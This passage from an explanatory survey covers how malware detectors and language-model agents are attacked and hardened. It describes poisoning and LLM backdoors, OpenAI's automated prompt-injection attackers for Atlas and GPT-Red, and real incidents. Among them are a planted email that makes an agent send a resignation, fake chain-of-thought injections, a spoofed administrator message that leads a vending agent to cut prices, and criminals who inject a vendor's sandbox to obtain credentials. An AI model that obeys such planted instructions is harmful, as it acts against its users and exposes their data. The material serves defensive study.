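At the start of a malware campaign, defenders may have only a few samples to train a detector on. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, simulated this with 57 families of Windows malware. For each family, he trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on five samples from that family and many from the others, then tested it on the family's ten newest samples. MalConv caught all ten in 34 of the families and missed 60 of the 570 test samples overall.

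Phantomware tries to fill the gap with synthetic training data. MalConv reduces every file to 128 numbers before classifying it, and Phantomware generates new sets of 128 numbers that might represent future variants of the family, without writing any actual malware.

It starts with harmless files, because there are many more of them. The program picks 1,000 that lie close to the few known malware samples and 1,000 at the outer edges of the harmless data. For each of the 128 numbers, it calculates the difference between the malware average and the average of the chosen harmless files, and gives more weight to the numbers that separate the two groups most cleanly. This produces a direction $\Delta$ that points from harmless files towards the new family. A synthetic sample is then

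$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha \Delta,$$

where $g$ is one of the chosen harmless files and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Rullo generated 50 of these samples per family, labelled them all malware, and retrained only the last layer of the network.

The number of missed samples fell from 60 to 12. Using 500 synthetic samples instead of 50 did not improve results further, so Rullo concludes that variety matters more than quantity. Preparing the data took about six minutes per family, while running eleven existing attacks to produce altered malware took about 655 minutes. Training on that malware worked about as well for most families, but clearly less well for five.

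The extra detections came with many more false alarms. Before retraining, MalConv wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless files. Afterwards it flagged between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. The method makes this likely, because a synthetic sample with $\alpha = 0.1$ is still very close to a harmless file but is labelled "malware". Lowering the original MalConv's threshold might achieve some of the same improvement without retraining. A fairer comparison would lower it until both models raised equally many false alarms, and then compare how much malware each caught.

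Rullo also reports that the retrained detectors caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial programs, or 96%. These were transferred attacks, designed to evade the original MalConv and then tested on the retrained versions. As with REPLICANT's finished samples, an attacker who could test programs against the retrained detectors would probably do much better. The 96% is therefore evidence of robustness to attackers who work from an old copy of the detector, but only weak evidence of robustness to those who adapt.

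### Poisoning

So far, attackers have influenced training data mainly by trying to evade the detector. In a poisoning attack, they do it on purpose.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, with spam containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The user or administrator correctly labels these messages as spam, and after retraining, words such as "meeting" count against legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

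The attacker did not need to falsify any labels, because the messages were spam and the damage came from their other content. A check for wrong labels would therefore have missed the attack.

Nelson and colleagues also described a focused attack, which blocks one particular message. For example, a company that knows a competitor is about to send a bid to a customer can send that customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. Once the customer's filter has learned from this spam, it may block the bid without making noticeably more mistakes on other mail.

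In the SpamBayes attack, the share of poisoned mail matters because the filter keeps learning from legitimate messages that "meeting" is an innocent word. An attacker can write only a minute fraction of a language model's vast training data, which might make language models safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

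Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones correspondingly more text. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, by adding documents with a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents produced the backdoor at every size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

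If the outcome depended on the share of poisoned text, the attacker would have needed over 20 times as many documents for the largest model. The result may differ from SpamBayes because the trigger appears almost nowhere in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to counteract the poisoned examples. An attacker can easily produce 250 web pages, but may find it harder to get them into a developer's training data.

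The experiment tested a fairly harmless behaviour, and it's unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for something more complicated, such as writing subtly insecure code. Developers also train their models further after this first stage, which might weaken a backdoor. But they can't assume that a large dataset makes poisoned documents harmless.

Active learning gives an attacker another way to gain influence. Suppose an attacker uploads 40 of the 4,700 apps that a store receives in a month, or less than 1%. If the attacker designs each one so that the detector has low confidence in its classification, all 40 may be among the 400 apps that the analyst labels. They would then make up 10% of the update and take up a tenth of the analyst's time.

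### Attacked malware as training data

Herzog and colleagues tested active learning on attacked samples. They trained detectors on Hypercube's apps from 2021 and updated them every month from January 2022 to December 2024. An attacker with full knowledge of the current detector altered every new malware sample by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code. The altered samples replaced the originals in the pool from which the detector's owner chose 400 apps to label. The attacker therefore determined what the new malware in the training data looked like, but this isn't quite poisoning, because the labels stayed correct and the attacker wanted only to evade the detector.

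In one version, the attacker stopped adding code as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless. Such an app lies just past the boundary, where the detector's confidence is lowest, so it has a good chance of reaching the analyst. In the other version, the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence also seemed high enough to keep the app out of the analyst's queue. The table gives average results for the last 30 months. The success rate counts only malware that the detector would have caught without the changes.

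| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacker stops early | Attack success, stops early | F1, attacker also avoids analyst | Attack success, avoids analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30.5 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 26.9 | 5.5 | 85.8% | 3.4 | 90.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 7.5 | 79.6% | 7.1 | 72.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 55.4% | 17.7 | 49.5% |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 25.2 | 36.2% | 25.8 | 34.4% |
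| HCC | 38.1 | 7.2 | 82.9% | 2.8 | 90.9% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 26.0% | 34.1 | 20.7% |

When the altered samples were kept out of the training data, the same attack beat all these detectors essentially every time, except RAMDA, which it beat 64.4% of the time. Learning from attacked malware therefore helped most of them, especially DRMD. Because the analyst labelled the altered samples correctly, training on them acted as a slow form of adversarial training.

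This was far too little for most of the detectors. The random forest had been the most robust detector after McFadden and colleagues hardened it on REPLICANT's varied examples, with attack success rates below 4%. Here it was trained on at most 400 labelled apps a month, altered by a greedy attack that tends to reuse the same pieces of code, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Designing a detector to cope with drift didn't help either. TIF, which trains a detector to rely on patterns that stay stable over time, had the second-best clean F1 of the existing detectors (39.6), but its F1 fell to 1.9 and 0.4 under the two attacks.

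Avoiding the analyst helped the attacker surprisingly little. It raised the attacker's success rate against HCC and SecSVM, but slightly lowered it against the random forest, DeepDrebin and DRMD. One possible reason is that the attacker had to guess from the previous six months how confident the detector needed to be for an app to bypass the analyst. When the guess was wrong, the analyst received a more heavily altered app, from which the detector may have learned more.

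The experiment is harsh on the defender because real attackers rarely know the detector completely, and not every malware author would use the same attack. But it also makes the defender's task easier by always providing the right label. Herzog and colleagues also tested monotone detectors, and the attack never got past them. They acknowledge that this design doesn't prevent poisoning. An attacker could add typical malware features to harmless apps, and a detector trained on those apps might start to treat the features as harmless.

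### Checking incoming data

A defender can wait before using a new sample, so that scanners have time to revise their verdicts. This corrects many honest labelling errors, but the detector is always out of date by the length of the wait. Requiring more scanners to agree makes labels more reliable without the delay, but the detector then no longer learns about malware that few scanners recognise, which is where it is needed most.

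An analyst can correct labels that the scanners got wrong, and the active-learning experiment under attack suggests that correct labels are valuable even when attackers choose the samples. But an analyst who checks 400 apps a month would leave more than nine-tenths of the apps in Hypercube unchecked. The analyst should choose some of the 400 at random, because checking only the apps the detector is unsure about would never find its confident mistakes. Each random app replaces one from which the detector would probably have learned more.

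Checking labels can't reveal an attack like the one on SpamBayes, in which every label is correct. Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring each message's effect on the filter instead. The owner trains the filter with and without the new message, compares the two versions on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if it lowers accuracy too much. This test identified the dictionary messages but failed against the focused attack, because the only message affected had not yet arrived and so could not be in the test mail.

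The test also takes a lot of computation, because checking 400 new apps means retraining the detector at least 400 times. That is feasible for a small spam filter but not for a large language model. The researchers also tried adjusting the spam filter's thresholds to the changed scores, which kept more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left much of the spam marked "unsure".

Checking each update as a whole takes less work. The owner tests the new model on a trusted set of samples and goes back to the previous version if performance drops. The trusted set has to include malware newly modified to evade detection. In the experiment by McFadden and colleagues, hardened detectors that received ordinary updates scored only 1.1 points lower on clean data than those that also trained on new attacks, yet the white-box attack succeeded against them 19.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for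 the others. The set must also stay up to date, since a detector that still does well on malware from 2022 may miss most of this year's. Updating the set takes more of the analyst's time, and each new sample needs the same scrutiny as the training data it will be used to check.

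## Attackers and defenders that learn together

McFadden and colleagues kept malware detectors robust by training them each month on new attacks, but the attacker in their test never changed its policy. A real attacker would respond to each new detector, and the detector's owner would respond in turn. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

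### A game with two rules

Suppose a defender's detector has time to apply only one of two rules to each app. Rule A looks at the permissions the app requests, and rule B looks at the web addresses it contacts. The attacker can disguise a malicious app's permissions or its addresses, but disguising both would break the app.

| | Attacker evades A | Attacker evades B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender uses A** | Malware gets through | Malware caught |
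| **Defender uses B** | Malware caught | Malware gets through |

If the defender uses A, attackers will evade A. The defender's best reply is to switch to B, so attackers start to evade B instead, and the defender switches back to A. This cycle can repeat forever, even though each side always makes the best possible reply to the other's last move. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' longer game similarly dropped and later readopted the same innocent-looking words.

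The defender can do better by choosing a rule at random for each app. If the defender uses A with probability $p$, malware that evades A gets through with probability $p$, and malware that evades B gets through with probability $1-p$. An attacker who knows $p$ picks the better of the two and succeeds with probability

$$\max(p,\, 1-p).$$

The attacker's best success rate is 70% if the defender uses A seven times in ten. It is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where the attacker succeeds half the time whichever disguise they choose. This holds even if the attacker knows that the defender is tossing a coin, as long as they can't see the result before submitting the app.

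Random choice helps much less if the attacker can keep trying. With a new coin toss for every submission, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1/2)^n$, which is 97% after five attempts and 99.9% after ten. If the defender tosses the coin only once and keeps the result secret, two attempts are always enough, because the attacker can try one disguise and then the other. The defender therefore needs to penalise failed attempts, for example by closing the account that submitted the app.

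The same idea appears in more realistic models. In 2017, Dritsoula and colleagues analysed a game in which an attacker tries to pass as an ordinary user. They found that the attacker tends to imitate normal behaviour, and that the defender should choose at random among a few detection thresholds.

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. A company that releases a malware detector is the side that commits first, since attackers can study the detector for as long as they like before they act. In the two-rule game, a defender who commits to a single rule loses every time, while one who commits to choosing between the rules by a fair coin flip loses half the time.

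To choose well, the side that commits first has to predict the reply. Adversarial training tries to do this by choosing weights that minimise the loss under the worst attack on those weights. When the attack is slow to run or the model is large, though, developers often settle for training an attacker against the current defender, then training the defender on the resulting attacks, and repeating. Each side then responds to the other's last version, which is how the two-rule game got stuck.

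Whether this process converges depends largely on whether the defender can learn to stop one attack without becoming weaker against another. If it can, and the attacker has a limited number of attacks, the defender will eventually learn to stop them all. If the defender has to give up one protection to gain another, training can cycle. General guarantees of convergence require the defender's loss to have a single valley for any fixed attack and the attacker's gain to have a single peak for any fixed model, conditions that neural networks don't satisfy.

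One way to deal with cycles is to respond to all of the opponent's past moves. If past attackers evaded A 60 times and B 40 times, the defender uses B, which would have caught the 60. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both sides do this in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the share of rounds they spend on each option approaches the best random mix. In our example, that mix is half and half for both sides. But this result describes the average over all rounds, and a company usually deploys only its latest model. That model still uses a single rule, and an attacker who knows the rule can evade it every time.

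A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may also forget how to resist earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep old attacks, or the attackers that produced them, for later training. *CoER* (2026), a method for defending language-model agents against prompt injection, trains each side against current and past versions of its opponent. It also uses the stored attackers to find remaining weaknesses, and gives the defender verified examples of how to respond. *CoDeL* (2026) builds a varied set of attacks for each task by altering and combining earlier ones. It mixes in clean examples with no attack so that the defender doesn't learn to treat all input as suspect.

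### Repeated retraining against malware

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared one round of retraining with several. They describe the contest as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^*(\theta)),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big).$$

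At the outer level, the defender chooses the detector's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average loss $L$ on the training data $D$. At the inner level, the attacker modifies each program $x$ to best evade that detector, using only changes in $S(x)$ that leave the program working. The attacker has a separate objective, $L_{\text{atk}}$, because it only wants malware to pass as harmless, whereas the defender also wants to avoid false alarms.

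The attacks came from MAB-malware, a program that modifies Windows malware through changes such as appending harmless content, adding or renaming sections, or blanking out certificate data. It starts without knowing how likely each kind of change is to help malware evade detection, and learns this by trial. After a successful evasion, it removes any unnecessary changes.

The detector was a random forest. In each round, the researchers ran MAB-malware on the training malware against the current detector, added the samples that evaded detection to all those from earlier rounds, and retrained the detector. They stopped when no new samples evaded detection. They did this separately for three malware families. The table gives the share of malware that evaded each detector.

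| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0.00% |

Repeated training clearly worked better than a single round here. It also made the remaining attacks take more queries. Against Strab's detector, the average per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118. Progress could be hard to see from one round to the next. The attacks on DCRat's detector produced 155 new successes in each of the first three rounds, then none, so a defender who stopped after two rounds would have concluded that retraining didn't work. For Strab, the numbers were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so a sharp drop in one round didn't mean that the attacks had stopped working.

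Jurečková and colleagues ran MAB-malware again on malware held back from training, with each finished detector as its target, so the attacker could respond to the final detectors. They used the same tool with the same list of possible changes and tried no other attack, so they tested only whether this tool could still evade the detectors. Their conclusion is broader: that the process reaches "near-total immunity" and an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing strategy. McFadden and colleagues' detectors also looked safe until the attacker acquired new pieces of harmless code.

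The experiment was also small. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples, and the percentages imply that only about 50 of the malicious ones were in each test set. If the true evasion rate were 5%, all 50 attempts would still fail about 8% of the time. With so few harmless files, the test can't measure the very low false-positive rates that a real detector needs.

### What happened in Go

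The board game Go is a cleaner test of repeated training because its rules determine which moves are allowed and who has won, so nobody can blame a defeat on a wrong label or an unrealistic attack. The best Go programs learned to play far better than any person by playing against copies of themselves. If contact with an improving opponent were enough to make a system robust, these programs should be robust.

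In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading free Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was bad at Go by ordinary standards. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

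KataGo's training presumably included few such positions, because it played against copies of itself, which were unlikely to play towards them. Self-play prepares a program for opponents that play as it does, so it can leave the program unprepared for an attacker that plays differently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against each defended program instead of reusing the old ones.

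| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions taken from the known attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training new attackers and retraining on them | 81% |
| A new program with a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of these defences worked against the known attacks, so testing them only against those attacks would have made them look successful. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of it without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured.

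The second defence is similar to what Jurečková and colleagues did with malware, but the results were very different. One likely reason is that an attacker has far more options in Go. MAB-malware chooses from a short list of changes, and five rounds or fewer were enough to cover the whole list. A Go player can reach the same trap through an enormous number of positions, and nine rounds covered only some of them. Language models seem closer to Go, since the same deception can be phrased in countless ways.

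### A trained attacker for a browser agent

Several groups have nevertheless applied joint training to language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual approach, in which attackers probe a fixed model and developers then patch it, produces attackers specialised in obsolete tricks and defenders that are always behind. Their method trains both sides continuously in a zero-sum game. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker first on single messages and then on whole conversations, before updating attacker and defender in alternation. The resulting defenders did better than the comparison models on safety benchmarks.

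OpenAI published the first detailed account of such a loop for a widely used agent in December 2025. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Anything the agent reads, including emails, shared documents and forum posts, could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for injections that work and then trains the agent to ignore them.

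The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. It writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a complete record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker reads the record, revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. Training rewards it for injections that succeed.

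This feedback is far more detailed than the yes-or-no verdict most attackers get from a malware detector. An outside attacker normally can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find problems before criminals do. The simulator also makes it practical to look for harm that takes many steps. According to OpenAI, the attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

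In the published example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains an updated agent on them, prioritising those that still fool the current version. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. If they see criminals using a new technique, they can imitate it in the simulator. By the time of the post, OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent trained this way.

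The post shows that the attacker can find serious problems, but it doesn't report how much the attack success rate fell after retraining, so we can't tell how many problems remain. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, takes the same approach much further. It is an attacking model trained mainly to find prompt injections, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a round of its training as follows:

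1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker may place text and what the attacker should achieve. The goal might be to make the defender upload a password file.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and revises them. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the results of the test runs.
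4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for them.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules in step 4 are needed because an attacker trained only to win will exploit any flaw in the game. In these environments, GPT-Red typically controls a single tool response or a few unprotected files. It may rewrite one search result, but not the search tool itself. Even so, some training attacks succeeded through ambiguities in the rules. One system message banned pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the answer as a violation, which is better evidence of a problem with the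 grader than of a weakness in the defender.

If defenders were rewarded only for resisting attacks, their easiest strategy would be to refuse everything. Requiring them to also finish the task removes this option. It also means the game isn't strictly zero-sum, since both sides can fail in the same round.

Testing attacks one after another helps GPT-Red because it can use each failure to decide what to change. Wallace and colleagues found that this sequential approach succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red's testing is sometimes methodical. When asked to extract a secret number, it repeatedly narrowed the range in which the number could lie.

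In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one kind of attack. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks developed for one often failed against the rest, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

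Wallace and colleagues also checked for forgetting by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, as one would expect if training were making progress rather than cycling. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed one.

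GPT-Red started with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and over time moved on to more elaborate deceptions. In a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continues from the planted conclusions as if it had reached them itself.

OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, the model family released in July 2026, so GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's opponents during this joint training. OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in the same way for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). Each new production model therefore learns from an attacker that has learned from that model's predecessors.

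### OpenAI's measurements

Almost all the evidence on GPT-Red comes from OpenAI, which tested its own models with its own attacker. To compare GPT-Red with people, the company rebuilt the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human competitors in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

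GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside the simulator. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from an administrator. This got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

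The case that GPT-Red improved the defender is more complicated. The table compares the share of attacks resisted by GPT-5.1, which predates GPT-Red and its precursors, with the share resisted by GPT-5.6. The first two rows come from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and their GPT-5.6 figures are for Sol, the largest of that model's three versions. The third row comes from Wallace and colleagues.

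| Attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known injections through connected services such as email | 64.9% | 100% |
| Known injections through search and other tools | 42.3% | 91.0% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 5.2% | 95.9% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many ways besides training on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on the first test. It would be fairer to compare the same model trained with and without GPT-Red. The small experiment with learning and fixed attackers comes closest to this.

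OpenAI's most widely reported claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often than its "best production model from just four months earlier" on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't name it in its announcement, and GPT-5.5's system card is dated 23 April, less than three months before GPT-5.6 came out. The baseline may therefore be an older model. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying failure rates, since it could describe a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

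The tests with GPT-Red itself are easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections, which are hidden in content that the agent reads, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts, according to OpenAI's August update to the system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real product, so attacks on the product should succeed less often.

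The Decoder (2026) points out that even a rate of about 3.8% lets many attacks through if the attacker can make hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and the successes may be concentrated in a few weak scenarios. But this is the same problem with retries as in the two-rule game, since an attacker can send many emails.

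Other results vary with how closely the test resembles the training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and the whole area of programming agents out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. It had never seen those attacks or settings, so it did generalise, but these rates are well below the 99.95% it achieved against direct injections. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about the same as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages and attacks hidden in images.

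A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests or becoming less capable. OpenAI reports that it checked for unnecessary refusals and that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected, which would mean that the model became more robust with little loss of performance on non-adversarial inputs.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes less favourable results from an evaluation, apparently by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, of how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The success rate was 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was hardly any improvement. It was 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

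Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, and one benchmark isn't conclusive. The result doesn't contradict the sixfold claim, which is about direct injections, because this benchmark appears to test indirect ones. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's report of steady gains against indirect attacks. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol in the quoted evaluation, but slightly more robust against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%, so the two tests seem to measure rather different things. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than injections in general, though differences in scenarios or settings could also explain the discrepancy.

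The Go experiment suggests testing GPT-5.6 against an attacker newly trained to beat it. GPT-Red could test and revise each attack on GPT-5.6, which made it a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But it had developed its general strategies against older models, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. Tseng and colleagues' defended Go programs also coped with some of the attackers they had trained against, but then lost most of their games to new ones. Wallace and colleagues report no test in which a new attacker was trained against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red for use on future models. Training one of them to attack GPT-5.6, before retraining GPT-5.6 itself, would measure how much of the model's robustness remains.

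## From incident reports to safeguards for language models

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with a large computing budget and no limit on how often it could test the target models. Criminals rarely have either advantage, so they may attack quite differently. Defenders can learn how criminals attack only from records of real attacks.

### Cheap tricks

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for criminals who use the gradient methods that dominate the research, and found none. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI systems, and could not find a case that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand.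 Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. For example, a phisher can write a company's name in a different font so that the detector no longer matches it to the company's logo.

These 9,000 pages are a biased sample because, as in active learning, the experts don't see pages that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. A good gradient method would aim to produce such pages. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove the claim in their title.

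Their economic argument is more convincing. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, but researchers usually measure attacks by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

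Real attackers also have to get past a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning, block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many test queries. Deep learning helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may never find out which action led to their detection, and an attack that needs thousands of quick answers from the model would fail.

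*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and normally can't query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients, and doesn't add a new search.

### What language models change

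Language models have lowered some of the prices on which the economic argument depends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group that the company links to Russian espionage. The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to modify and rebuild it until none did.

This is a black-box search much like REPLICANT's, with the detector's verdict as feedback. It needs no gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common. What is new is that coding agents now do that kind of engineering, so attackers may adapt to detectors far more often than they did in 2022, still without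 calculating gradients.

The same Anthropic report describes a prompt injection attack by real criminals. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in the automated sandbox that an AI vendor used for evaluations. This exposed the sandbox's credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says that every attempt to get it failed. Malware could also contain instructions aimed at a language model that an analyst uses to examine suspicious files. The analyst's model would then be exposed to prompt injection in the same way as a browser agent that opens a malicious email.

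Other companies' reports give a mixed picture. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing methods. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware, already in use, that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen the most advanced hacking groups attack leading AI models directly, though private companies often tried to copy such models by querying them. In May, it reported the first attack code it believes someone developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. None of these cases involves gradients, but together they suggest that attacks needing few resources are no longer necessarily simple.

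### From a detection to a defence

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for handling misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. For example, a monitoring tool might flag an account that keeps asking Claude to rewrite a program after antivirus software has caught it. Investigators would read the account's activity to work out what the user wanted and how they tried to get it. If the evidence allowed, investigators would also identify the user, which may connect the account to others. They would then ban the accounts.

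A ban is quick but easy to get around. OpenAI's October report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from paying customers.

A description of the technique is more useful in the long run because it can apply to other accounts. For the account above, it might be "rebuilds malware each time a security product detects it". Engineers can use the description to write a rule that finds the same pattern in other accounts, or to label examples for training a classifier. The company can also share it with governments and other companies.

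Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, show how Anthropic did this on a larger scale. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score. Evading defences was the most common type of activity, found in 84.4% of accounts. Only 6.5% used Claude to move through a network they had already broken into, but these accounts had the highest average risk. The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of its risk.

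Anthropic says it responded by extending its classifiers and probes (small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity) to cover the techniques associated with high risk scores. On its most capable models, it also began to block some requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to continue work that would otherwise look suspicious.

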